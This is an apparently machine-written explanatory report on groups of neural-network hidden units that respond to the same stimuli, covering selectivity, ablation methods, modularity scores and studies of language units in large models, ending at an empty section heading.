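# Modules of hidden units that respond to the same stimuli, and whether they can be combined or used alone

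## Hidden units, their responses, and what a module is

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label for the image, through many small calculations arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list. The last layer is the output layer, and the layers between it and the input are hidden layers. A hidden unit is one entry in the list that a hidden layer computes. In a trained network, several hidden units often respond to the same things, such as anything red. Such a group looks like a part of the network with its own function, but it may or may not behave like one when a later layer combines it with other groups or when the rest of the network is removed.

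### Layers, weights and activations

To compute a hidden unit's value, the network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear activation function $\phi$ to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay put, while activations change with every input. In the notation of *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a textbook chapter, the activation of unit $j$ is

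$$\text{out}[j] = \phi\Big(\sum_k \text{in}[k]\, w[k,j]\Big)$$

where $\text{in}[k]$ is the $k$-th incoming number, $w[k,j]$ is the weight between it and unit $j$, and the bias is the weight on one extra input that always equals 1. A common choice of $\phi$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into 0. Some nonlinearity has to be there: a linear function of a linear function is just another linear function, so without it the extra layer would add nothing.

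The same chapter describes a network with three inputs $x$, $y$ and $z$, each 0 or 1, whose output should equal $y$ when $x$ is 1 and $z$ when $x$ is 0. Two hidden units are enough. The first computes $\max(0, x+y-1)$ and the second $\max(0, -x+z)$. For the input $x=1, y=1, z=0$, their activations are 1 and 0. The output unit multiplies each activation by 10, adds the results, subtracts 5, and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1. This gives about 0.993, close to the correct output of 1.

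A person who knew what each unit was for chose those weights. When a training procedure found weights for the same problem, the first hidden unit was $\max(0,\ 2.47x + 0.0000236y - 2.74z + 2.74)$. The trained network is accurate to within 1%, but its weights are hard to explain even at this size, and a second training run can produce quite different ones. The wiring doesn't help much either. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, shows a network with 4 inputs, 5 hidden units and 3 outputs in which every input influences every hidden unit and every hidden unit influences every output. Those 35 connections don't divide the units into groups. So people who want to know what a hidden unit does usually study its behaviour before its weights.

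### Stimuli and selectivity

A stimulus is an input, or a feature of inputs such as redness, to which researchers measure a unit's response. Both the word and the method come from neuroscience. Researchers show the network many inputs, record the unit's activation for each one, and compare the average activations for different kinds of input. A unit is selective if some kinds of input activate it much more than others.

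Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, turned this into a number. For each class of image in a test set they computed a unit's mean activation. They then took the highest of these class means, $\mu_{max}$, and the mean activation over all the other classes, $\mu_{-max}$, and defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

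A unit that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8 on the index. The index is 0 when the average is the same for every class, and 1 when the unit is active for only one class. A unit that carries a little information about every class gets a low score, so Morcos and colleagues repeated their analysis with mutual information, which should detect such units, and found qualitatively similar results. They measured selectivity only for whole classes, not for features.

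A high selectivity score doesn't necessarily mean that the network depends on the unit. Morcos and colleagues tested this by switching units off. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from losing it was only 0.095, and many highly selective units hardly mattered. In networks that classify small photographs, the correlation was negative, at −0.428.

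Part of the explanation is that average accuracy can hide damage to particular classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes a unit that responds to beds in a network trained to recognise places. Removing it barely lowers overall accuracy but badly impairs recognition of the classes that involve beds. This supports the idea that selective units can matter for specific classes, but it doesn't show that networks need them. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos later trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity and found that selectivity was largely unnecessary and that reducing it sometimes improved performance. A selectivity score therefore identifies the stimuli that drive a unit, but finding out whether anything downstream relies on that unit takes a different experiment.

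### The ordinary idea of a module

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, describe modular design as dividing a system for a complex problem into subsystems, or modules, that solve simpler problems and that engineers can analyse, debug and recombine independently. The idea has roots outside neural networks. In engineering, a designer can replace a component with a better one or reuse a component in a new product. In biology, bodies divide into organs and organs into tissues. In psychology, Jerry Fodor applied the idea to the mind.

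*Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) reviews this history and gives typical modules three properties: they specialise in particular functions, they exchange little information with each other, and they are largely autonomous, meaning that they don't rely on other modules to do their work. Cars and well-written programs tend to have all three properties because somebody designed them that way. Nobody designs the hidden layers of a trained network in that much detail, so a group of units with one of the properties may not have the others. Complete separation may not even be desirable. Lange and colleagues point out that distinct functions often have to share information. For example, knowing what an object is helps to locate it in a cluttered scene, and knowing where it is helps to identify it.

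A shared response is the easiest property of hidden units to observe. This report uses "response-defined module" for a group of hidden units that respond to the same stimuli, and differently from units outside the group. The term is not an established one, although grouping units by similarity is a well-established practice. Lange and colleagues treat a module as a cluster of similarly functioning units, and they compute a modularity score for how cleanly a layer splits into such clusters. They offer this as a workable basis for experiments, not as a settled definition of a module. A shared response does not guarantee that the group does a sub-task, or that it could do one alone. Researchers have to interfere with the network to find out.

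### Ablation

The standard way to intervene on hidden units is ablation, which means replacing the activations of some units with other values, without changing the weights, and observing how the output changes. Ablation has three common forms. In the descriptions below, $A(x)$ is a unit's activation on input $x$, and the example unit outputs 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the other half.

- Zero ablation replaces $A(x)$ with 0 on every input.
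- Mean ablation replaces $A(x)$ with the unit's average over a dataset, which for the example unit is 0.5.
- Resample ablation replaces $A(x)$ with $A(x')$, the activation on some other input $x'$ drawn at random. The example unit then outputs 0 or 1 with equal chances, whatever the real input is.

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) lists zero ablation as the most common form of ablation. Its results are also the easiest to misread. The example unit normally outputs 0 on half of all inputs, so zero ablation makes it send the later layers the same signal for every input as it normally sends for that half. Replacing the output with its mean, 0.5, has a different drawback: the unit never normally produces that value, and the later layers never received it in training.

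Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of ablating a unit. Deletion is the loss of the information the unit carried about the input, and spoofing is the insertion of wrong or incoherent information by the replacement value. Only deletion reflects how much the unit matters, so Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement value that does the least harm. They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI language model, using a task in which the model completes a sentence with the right one of two names. For the median component, the harm under the best constant was 11.1% of that under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. The rest of the harm under those three methods was spoofing, so most of what they measured for a typical component was damage from the replacement value rather than the loss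 of the component.

Researchers haven't settled on one form of ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls replacing activations with their mean slightly more principled than replacing them with zero, because an activation of zero isn't special. Morcos and colleagues had earlier found that the mean did more damage than zero in their networks, and used zero. Anyone who claims that a module "fails when ablated", or that it fails when everything else is ablated, has to report the replacement values used.

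### Necessity, sufficiency and double dissociation

A group of units is necessary for a behaviour, such as recognising red things, if ablating (removing) the group breaks the behaviour. The group is sufficient if the network still produces the behaviour when all the other units are ablated.

Necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with logic gates. Suppose a component C switches on only if A and B are both on. Then A is necessary but not sufficient, because C also needs B. Now suppose C switches on if either A or B is on. Then each is sufficient, but neither is necessary. The second arrangement is common enough in real networks to cause trouble. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), removing two particular units together did more harm than the two single removals added up, because each unit had compensated for the loss of the other.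 Anyone who ablated them only one at a time would have underestimated the importance of both.

A component's activation can be sufficient to restore a network's behaviour even if the component could not produce that behaviour alone. Heimersheim and Nanda usually test sufficiency by running the network on a corrupted input and copying in a few activations from a run on the clean input. If the correct behaviour returns, those activations were sufficient to restore it. In their made-up example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early component copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron detects the two words together and produces the answer. Copying in the later neuron's activation restores the answer, but the neuron could compute that activation only because the early component had copied the information about "Nobel" in the clean run.

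A component can be necessary for recognising red because the network needs it for every task, and removing any large set of components reduces the network's capacity. To control for the size of the set, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared each ablation with the ablation of a random set matched for size and type. They studied circuits, which are small subsets of a model's components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour, in five language models and on six tasks. On most tasks, ablating circuits of fairly large components lowered accuracy more than ablating the random sets did. But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did when one method picked out the circuits, and by 5.4 points more with another method.

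Double dissociation tests whether two modules are separable. Ablating one harms task A but spares task B, and ablating the other harms B but spares A. For example, without the first module a network confuses colours but still tells shapes apart, and without the second it confuses shapes but still tells colours apart. The test comes from the study of brain damage. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) call it the gold standard for modularity and describe selectivity as a proxy that researchers use in its place. Two groups of units can be active at different times without being separable, so ablations are needed to show that one function survives the loss of the other.

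Saha and colleagues studied networks trained on eleven small cognitive tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report which of two overlapping stimuli was stronger. In networks with one kind of activation function, 74% of the units specialised in one of these two tasks, and ablating each task's units impaired mainly that task. This is good evidence that the two tasks use separate groups of units. However, most of the network's units stayed active during each ablation, so a group that passes this test may still depend on units outside it.

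### A toy network

In a small invented example, a network has four hidden units, and its stimuli are four pictures that occur equally often: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. Units 1 and 2 output 1 for red pictures and 0 otherwise, and units 3 and 4 output 1 for circles and 0 otherwise.

| Stimulus | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
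| Red square | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Can a later unit combine the red pair with the circle pair to compute something that neither pair represents alone? If we kept only units 1 and 2 and their inputs, would that pair still work?

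## Grouping units by the stimuli they respond to

The colour pair and the circle pair in the toy network are easy to spot because the units in each pair have identical columns in the table. In a trained network, a layer can have thousands of units, and their responses are often similar but not identical. To find response-defined modules in such a layer, researchers have to choose a set of stimuli, a measure of how similarly two units respond to them, and a rule for dividing the units into groups. Under the choices Lange and colleagues made, the response-defined modules are the groups in the division of a layer that has the highest modularity score, Q, for a given set of stimuli.

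### Measuring how similarly two units respond

Let $h_i(x_k)$ be the activation of unit $i$ on the $k$-th of $K$ stimuli, and let $\bar{h}_i$ be its average over all of them. The similarity of units $i$ and $j$ is the absolute value of their covariance:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{K-1}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(h_i(x_k)-\bar{h}_i\big)\big(h_j(x_k)-\bar{h}_j\big)\right|$$

Each bracket is one unit's response to one stimulus minus that unit's average response. The product is positive if both units are above their averages or both are below, and negative if one is above and the other below.

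In the toy network, every unit averages 0.5 and is always 0.5 above or below that average. Units 1 and 2 are always on the same side of their averages, so the product of their deviations is 0.25 for each of the four pictures, and their covariance is 1/3. Units 1 and 3 are on the same side for the red circle and the blue square and on opposite sides for the other two pictures, so the products cancel and their covariance is 0.

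Covariance also depends on how large the activations are. If unit 2 output 10 for red pictures instead of 1, its covariance with unit 1 would be ten times as large, although it would still respond to the same pictures. Lange and colleagues didn't want a few highly variable units to dominate the result, so they also used a normalised version:

$$\hat{S}_{ij} = \frac{S_{ij}}{\max\big(\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}},\ \varepsilon\big)}$$

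Here $S_{ii}$ is the variance of unit $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive number that prevents division by zero. For units that vary at all, $\hat{S}_{ij}$ is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation, which lies between 0 and 1. In the toy network it is 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs.

Taking the absolute value of the correlation can group units that respond to opposite stimuli. A unit that outputs 1 for blue pictures and 0 for red ones has a correlation of −1 with unit 1, so their similarity is 1. It would join the colour pair even though it is never on when the other two are. That is reasonable if the members of a module should carry the same information, but these units don't "respond to the same stimuli" in the usual sense.

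### Scoring a division into groups

To get from similarities to groups, Lange and colleagues borrowed a method from network science, where researchers use it to find communities in webs of connections. They first set each unit's similarity to itself to zero, because it says nothing about groups. Then they divide every remaining similarity by the total, so that all the entries add up to 1. Call the results $\tilde{A}_{ij}$, and let $d_i = \sum_j \tilde{A}_{ij}$ be unit $i$'s share of all the similarity in the layer. For a division of the layer into groups $g$, the score is

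$$Q = \sum_{g}\left[\ \sum_{i,j \in g}\tilde{A}_{ij} \;-\; \Big(\sum_{i \in g} d_i\Big)^2\ \right]$$

The first term is the fraction of all similarity that lies inside group $g$. It can't be used alone, because putting every unit in one group always gives the maximum of 1. The second term subtracts the fraction expected by chance, assuming the similarity between units $i$ and $j$ is the product of their shares, $d_i d_j$. A group therefore adds to the score only if its members are more similar to each other than expected from their overall similarity to other units.

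The toy network has four nonzero entries (1 with 2, 2 with 1, 3 with 4, and 4 with 3), each equal to 0.25 after the division. Each pair contains half of all the similarity. Each unit's share is 0.25, so a pair's combined share is 0.5, and the chance term is 0.5 squared, or 0.25. The division into two pairs scores

$$Q = (0.5 - 0.25) + (0.5 - 0.25) = 0.5$$

Putting all four units into one group scores 1 − 1 = 0, and putting each in its own group scores −0.25. Of the 15 ways to divide four units, the division into colour and shape scores highest. A real layer has too many possible divisions to check, so Lange and colleagues start from a rough division and repeatedly reassign randomly chosen units to look for a better score.

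The chance baseline is the most debatable part of the method. It comes from the study of random graphs, where it makes sense to imagine the same connections rewired at random. Lange and colleagues doubt that it carries over to similarities between units. One reason is that similarities constrain each other. If unit 1 correlates perfectly with unit 2, and unit 2 with unit 3, then unit 1 must correlate perfectly with unit 3. In a network of friendships, by contrast, two people with a mutual friend may never have met. A high Q shows that a layer splits into clusters more cleanly than this baseline, which may not be the right one for similarities.

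### The same network with different stimuli

The four pictures in the toy example occur equally often, so colour gives no information about shape. Suppose instead that colour and shape have a correlation of $r$, with red pictures more likely to be circles. The similarity within each pair is still 1, but the similarity between a colour unit and a shape unit rises from 0 to $r$. Counting both orders, there are 4 entries of 1 within the pairs and 8 entries of $r$ between them. The fraction of similarity within the pairs is therefore $4/(4+8r)$. The chance term is still 1/2, because each pair still has half of the total. The division into colour and shape now scores

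$$Q = \frac{1}{1+2r} - \frac{1}{2}$$

This falls as $r$ grows and is negative once $r$ exceeds 0.5. For example, $r$ is 0.6 for a set of ten pictures containing four red circles, one red square, one blue circle and four blue squares. The division into colour and shape then scores about −0.05, below the 0 for a single group. No other division scores above 0 either, so by this method the layer has one module instead of two.

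The weights have not changed, so every unit still computes what it did before. Modules defined by responses therefore depend on the stimuli and their frequencies as well as on the network. In the extreme case, where researchers show only red circles and blue squares, all four units respond identically, and no analysis of those responses could separate colour from shape.

The threshold is 0.5 because the example is small. The chance term includes each unit's expected similarity with itself, but the first term does not, and this mismatch lowers the score most for small groups. With $m$ units in each group instead of two, the score is $(m-1)/(m-1+mr) - 1/2$, which is negative only when $r$ exceeds $(m-1)/m$. For groups of ten units, the threshold is 0.9. At $r = 0.6$, the division would still score higher than a single group, but its score would fall to 0.1, from 0.5 at $r = 0$.

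### Units that are active in the same tasks

Researchers can also compare responses across whole tasks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 experiment of this kind as an example of modules that emerge from training without anyone building them in. Neuroscientists trained recurrent networks, whose hidden units feed back into each other over time, on 20 small cognitive tasks. In most tasks, a network received one or two stimuli and had to respond in the correct direction, sometimes after a delay.

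For each of a network's 256 hidden units, the experimenters computed a task variance for each of 20 tasks, which is how much the unit's activation varies across that task's stimuli. They divided each unit's 20 variances by the largest of them, then grouped units with similar results using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

One example network had about 15 clusters, most of which served several tasks that share a step. One cluster, for instance, specialised in tasks that require a response in the direction opposite to the stimulus. Another analysis covered two tasks in which the network sees two kinds of information and has to ignore one of them. There was one group of units for the first task, one for the second, and one that was equally active in both. Switching off the first group made the network fail at the first task but left the other tasks intact, and switching off the second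 group did the same for the second task. Switching off the shared group impaired all the decision-making tasks. The two specialised groups were therefore separable, but neither was enough for its task without the shared group.

These clusters are looser than modules based on covariance, because their members are active in the same tasks but may respond to different stimuli. For example, a unit that prefers stimuli on the left and a unit that prefers stimuli on the right can have the same task variance on every task, and so end up in the same cluster.

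Clusters also don't always form. The experimenters trained 256 networks with different settings, and among those that learned all 20 tasks, the number of clusters ranged from 2 to 30, the lowest and highest numbers their procedure allowed. The activation function had the largest effect. Over 80% of the networks with ReLU, or a smooth version of it, had more than five clusters. About 80% of the networks whose activation function levels off for large inputs had only two. The experimenters couldn't explain this difference.

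### Units that respond to sentences

To find the areas of the human brain that process language, neuroscientists compare responses to sentences with responses to strings of made-up words. They call a test of this kind a localizer. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same localizer to large language models, which are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They recorded the units at the output of each transformer block, the repeating group of layers that makes up such a model. Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta, has 131,072 of these units. For each unit they computed a t-value:

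$$t = \frac{m_s - m_n}{\sqrt{v_s/240 + v_n/240}}$$

Here $m_s$ and $m_n$ are the unit's mean activations on sentences and on non-words, and $v_s$ and $v_n$ are the variances. The t-value is high if the unit is reliably more active for sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues took the units with the highest t-values, up to 1% of the total, as the model's language units.

A ranking always has a top 1%, so this procedure would yield "language units" in any network, even an untrained one. The evidence that the units matter comes from ablation. In ten models, AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the top 0.125% (about 164 units in a model the size of Llama-3-8B) and, for comparison, equally many random units. On three sets of language tests, ablating the language units had a large effect (0.8 standard deviations) and ablating random units had a very small one (0.1). Without the top 1%, five example models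 could no longer complete "The quick brown fox" and produced fragments or repetitions. When a random 1% was ablated instead, one of the five wrote about a lazy lamb and the other four completed the sentence as usual.

That is strong evidence that the units matter for language, but weaker evidence that they form one module. The localizer only requires each unit to prefer sentences to non-words, so the units may have nothing else in common. In the toy network, a localizer that contrasted red circles with blue squares would pick out all four units, because each is on for red circles and off for blue squares. Sentences and strings of non-words likewise differ in two ways, since only sentences have real words and grammatical structure.

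AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the two mixed cases, using scrambled lists of real words and grammatical sentences with made-up content words. The average response of the language units resembled that of human language areas, which respond most to sentences, less to the mixed cases, and least to scrambled non-words. But the four toy units show the same pattern even though they form two separate modules. Their average response is 1 for the red circle, 0.5 for the red square and the blue circle, and 0 for the blue square. Telling one module from two requires comparing the units with each other instead of averaging over them.

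The approach worked less well for other abilities. To find units for demanding reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted 100 hard arithmetic problems with 100 easy ones. To find units for reasoning about other people's beliefs, they contrasted 10 stories about false beliefs with 10 about outdated photographs, maps or signs. Ablating the selected units had the expected specific effect in only three of ten models for demanding reasoning and four of ten for beliefs. Most of these models, which had at most 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights), may have no such specialised units. The stimuli, especially the 10 stories of each kind, may also have been too few or too narrow to reveal them.

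Han and colleagues provide some evidence for specialised reasoning units, but they selected the units differently. They wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", and estimated how much each unit contributed to the change in the answer. They did this for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, and kept the top 0.1% of units for each task. The selected sets overlapped by an average of 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Ablating one task's units lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5% on tasks outside it. However, the six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters, so the study differed from the localizer studies in model size as well as selection method. Either difference could explain why Han and colleagues found specialisation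 where the localizer studies often had not.

The two studies also differ on language. According to AlKhamissi and colleagues, a model without its language units can't understand its input and so fails at every task given in words. Han and colleagues found that ablating the units for language tasks lowered accuracy in other domains by less than 0.5%. The choice of stimuli is a likely reason. A contrast between sentences and gibberish picks out units for almost anything that makes text readable, whereas a contrast between "the key is" and "the keys are" isolates one point of grammar. Han and colleagues also ablated a much smaller fraction of units, which probably contributed to the difference.

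### Finding modules and topics together

All of these experiments start from categories that researchers chose in advance, such as sentences or arithmetic. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* by grouping the units and the inputs at the same time. They ran text samples through three open Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They rescaled each unit's activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then recorded their average absolute value on each sample.

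Yu and colleagues then looked for $K$ modules, each consisting of a set of units $U_k$ and a set of samples $S_k$. They searched for the division that maximises the product of two quantities:

$$\xi = \frac{\sum_k \sum_{i \in U_k,\, j \in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|} \qquad\qquad B = \frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the recorded activation of unit $i$ on sample $j$, and $|U_k|$ and $|S_k|$ are the numbers of units and samples in module $k$. The first quantity, $\xi$, is the average activation of units on the samples in their own module. The second, $B$, is low if any module is tiny. Without it, the best division could be one huge module and many very small ones. The algorithm goes through the units one by one, moves each to the module where it raises the product most, does the same for the samples, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

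The resulting modules correspond to recognisable topics. Programming, mathematics and writing appeared whether Yu and colleagues asked for 10, 15 or 20 modules, and the single writing module among the 10 became separate modules for creative, formal and professional writing among the 20. To measure how informative the modules are, they trained a simple classifier to predict each sample's category from only its average activation in each module. In the largest model, the classifier was right 82.4% of the time with 15 modules and 79.1% of the time with 15 groups from k-means, so ordinary clustering of the units captures most of the information the classifier needs.

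The method can't fully justify the word "decoupled" in the title, because Yu and colleagues assumed that modules don't overlap by requiring every unit and every sample to belong to exactly one. They describe a unit's assigned module as its primary function and suggest looking for other memberships afterwards. The restriction is awkward for conjunctions. A red circle activates both the colour pair and the circle pair, but this method would have to assign it to only one. The classifier test also uses only activations, so it can't show whether the model needs the programming module to write programs.

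### Copies, constant units and accidental agreement

Duplicate units are the easiest way to get a high modularity score. If we delete unit 2 from the toy network, the remaining units can still distinguish red from blue, because unit 1 has the same output. But unit 1 no longer has a similar unit to be grouped with, and the best score falls from 0.5 to 0. The score depends on redundancy as well as on the number of separate functions. Lange and colleagues found the same effect in trained networks, where dropout, a training method that switches off random units, raised Q by making units near-copies of each other. They remark that this has little to do with what people normally mean by a module.

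Units that are always on cause the opposite problem. Suppose that a fifth unit outputs 1 for every picture. Its output never varies, so its covariance with every other unit is 0, and $\varepsilon$ makes its normalised similarity 0 too. It therefore has no effect on Q, whichever group it joins. The same is true of a dead unit that always outputs 0, but unit 5 may be useful. If a later unit computes $\max(0, \text{unit 5} - \text{unit 1})$, it responds to blue pictures, and it would never respond to anything if unit 5 were zero-ablated. Mean ablation would not reveal this, because it would leave unit 5's output unchanged. Whether a unit is constant can also depend on the stimuli. If researchers showed only red pictures, units 1 and 2 would be constant, and the analysis would no longer find the colour module.

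The last difficulty is that units may respond alike only on the chosen stimuli. Suppose that unit 2 responds to any warm colour. On the four pictures its responses are identical to those of unit 1, which responds only to red. If we add an orange circle and an orange square, and all six pictures occur equally often, the correlation between the two units drops from 1 to 0.5. We can discover such a difference only by trying stimuli for which the candidate explanations predict different responses. AlKhamissi and colleagues did some of this by giving their models arithmetic equations, computer code and random characters. The language units responded more strongly to natural language than to any of these. This makes it unlikely that the units respond to orderly text of any kind, although it doesn't rule out every other feature that sentences share.

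## Shared responses, shared effects and dense connections

Units that respond to the same stimuli don't necessarily have the same effect on the output, because later layers may use each of them differently. Researchers have used the word "module" for three kinds of group: units with similar responses, units with similar effects on the output, and units with dense connections to each other. These groups often have different members, so evidence about one kind doesn't automatically apply to another.

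### One network, three ways to group it

To illustrate the difference, suppose the toy network has one input that is 1 for red pictures and another that is 1 for circles. The red input feeds units 1 and 2, and the circle input feeds units 3 and 4. Output unit A adds up units 1 and 3, and output unit B adds up units 2 and 4. These are the only connections, and each has a weight of 1.

Grouping by response puts unit 1 with unit 2. Grouping by effect puts unit 1 with unit 3, because both change A and neither changes B. The connections don't support one grouping over the other, because they form a ring from the red input through unit 1, A, unit 3, the circle input, unit 4, B and unit 2, and back to the red input. Cutting two opposite links divides the ring into equal halves. Some of these cuts keep the colour units together, and others keep the units that feed A together.

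| Basis for grouping | Computed from | Question it answers | Groups in the toy network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar responses | Activations on a set of stimuli | What do the units carry information about? | 1 with 2, 3 with 4 |
| Similar effects | Changes in the output or the error when activations change | What do the units contribute to the output? | 1 with 3, 2 with 4 |
| Dense connections | Weights | Where can one divide the network while cutting the least weight? | Either |

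Grouping units by response helps locate where a layer carries information about colour, while grouping them by effect helps predict which units influence the same outputs. Dense connections are a natural starting point for dividing a network into pieces to study separately. None of the three groupings shows that a group could work without the rest of the network.

### Measuring what drives two units and what they drive

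Lange and colleagues call two units similar "upstream" if inputs drive them in similar ways, and similar "downstream" if they affect the output in similar ways. They compared two measures of each kind of similarity. One upstream measure is the covariance of the units' activations, described in the previous section.

The other upstream measure is input sensitivity. Let $x_a$ be one number in the input, such as the brightness of one pixel. The derivative $\partial h_i/\partial x_a$ is the rate at which unit $i$'s activation changes when that pixel changes slightly. Two units are similar if the same pixels move both of them:

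$$S^{\text{in}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_a \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_a}\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_a}\right|$$

The derivatives are evaluated at the $k$-th of $K$ inputs. Input sensitivity can give a different answer from covariance. Suppose two units respond to the digit 7, one because of the pixels in its horizontal stroke and the other because of those in its slanted stroke. Their covariance is high, but their input sensitivity is 0 because no pixel affects both. Similarly, in the toy network, a strong correlation between colour and shape in the pictures merged the two response-defined modules, but the input sensitivity of a colour unit and a shape unit is 0 for any set of pictures. Two units can also have low covariance but high input sensitivity.

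Output sensitivity is the downstream counterpart. Let $y_c$ be the network's score for class $c$ in its last layer. Two units are similar if small changes in their activations move the same scores:

$$S^{\text{out}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_c \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_i}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_j}\right|$$

In the toy network, units 1 and 3 both have a derivative of 1 for A and 0 for B, so their similarity is 1. Unit 2 has 0 for A and 1 for B, so its similarity to unit 1 is 0.

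The last measure uses the loss $L$, the number that expresses how wrong the network is on an input and that training tries to reduce:

$$S^{\text{hess}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right|$$

The Hessian is the table of these second derivatives for all pairs of units. Each entry is the rate at which unit $i$'s effect on the loss changes as unit $j$'s activation changes. If the two units' contributions to the loss are additive, the entry is 0. Lange and colleagues took the idea from Lipson, who argued in 2007 that a part of a system is less modular the more its effect on the system's function depends on elements outside that part.

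If the toy network's loss is the squared error of A plus the squared error of B, the Hessian links unit 1 to unit 3 but not to unit 2, just as output sensitivity does. The two measures can differ in classifiers, which usually use cross-entropy as their loss. In a ReLU network, the second derivatives of this loss shrink towards 0 on inputs that the network classifies with near certainty, so the Hessian mainly reflects inputs on which the network is unsure. Output sensitivity does not have this bias.

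### Four predictions that failed

Each of the four measures also has a normalised version. Lange and colleagues used all eight, with the modularity score Q, on networks trained to recognise the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard set of small images. The main networks had two hidden layers of 64 units each and differed in regularisation (changes to training that are meant to stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely). The methods were dropout, an L2 penalty (which adds the squares of the weights to the loss) and an L1 penalty (which adds their absolute values).

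Lange and colleagues trained networks with nine strengths of L2, seven strengths of L1 and 14 rates of dropout, from 5% to 70%. Nine runs for each of these 30 settings gave 270 networks. In the preprint, they discarded 21 networks with a test accuracy below 80%, analysed the remaining 249, and used 500 untrained networks for comparison. The published version instead uses 100 untrained networks for each architecture, and adds wider networks (two layers of 256 units) and deeper ones (five layers of 64), bringing the number of trained networks to over 300.

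Before the experiment, Lange and colleagues wrote down four predictions, and all of them turned out to be wrong to some degree.

- They expected dropout to lower Q by spreading each function over many units. It raised Q more than either penalty did, especially on the upstream measures and in the first hidden layer.
- They expected L2 to make little difference. The penalty stays the same if one rotates the axes of a layer's activations, whereas Q depends on how the activations line up with single units. L2 raised Q.
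- They expected L1 to raise Q by removing weights between subnetworks. Its effect was surprisingly weak and resembled that of L2, possibly because both penalties left similar proportions of the weights close to 0.
- They expected all the measures to show the same trends. The trends depended on the measure.

In the wider networks, dropout had a much smaller advantage over the penalties, and L1 began to raise Q on the downstream measures, as predicted. However, a slightly excessive L1 penalty stopped the networks from learning well. In the deeper networks, dropout raised the upstream scores most in early layers and the downstream scores most in late layers. Whether "modularity" rises can therefore depend on which measure and layer a researcher picks.

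### Upstream and downstream groups

Different scores matter less if the measures still group the same units together, so Lange and colleagues compared the groups that the eight measures produced within the same layer of the same network. The upstream measures mostly agreed with each other, as did the downstream measures, but upstream and downstream groups agreed little. Normalisation made little difference to these results.

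One objection, which a reviewer raised, is that a layer may have many divisions that score almost equally well. Two measures could then produce different groups by accident, even if the underlying similarities were much the same. Lange and colleagues therefore scored the best division under one measure using the similarities from another, and vice versa, and averaged the two results:

$$\frac{Q(\tilde{A}_1, P_2) + Q(\tilde{A}_2, P_1)}{2}$$

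Here $\tilde{A}_1$ and $\tilde{A}_2$ are the scaled similarities under the two measures, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the best divisions for each. If the disagreement were accidental, the best division for one measure would still score well on the other's similarities. In the toy network, each division gets the lowest possible score on the other measure's similarities. For example, the groups by response score 0.5 on the response similarities, but the groups by effect score −0.5 because they separate every similar pair. In the trained networks, this test largely confirmed the split between upstream and downstream measures.

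Training did not cause the split, and it slightly increased the agreement between upstream and downstream groups. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so this agreement is not evidence of a learned function. The agreement among the upstream measures appeared only with training.

These results come from small networks and one easy dataset. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that recognising digits may not have a meaningful modular solution, and that the two kinds of group may match better in larger models with more structured tasks. Still, the mismatch appeared in the wide and deep networks too, so a clean division of a layer by stimuli is weak evidence that later layers use each group as a whole. Lange and colleagues compare this to research on disentanglement, which aims to build networks where distinct features of the world drive distinct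 groups of units. Several studies have found that networks with this property don't necessarily do better on new tasks.

### Dropout and redundancy

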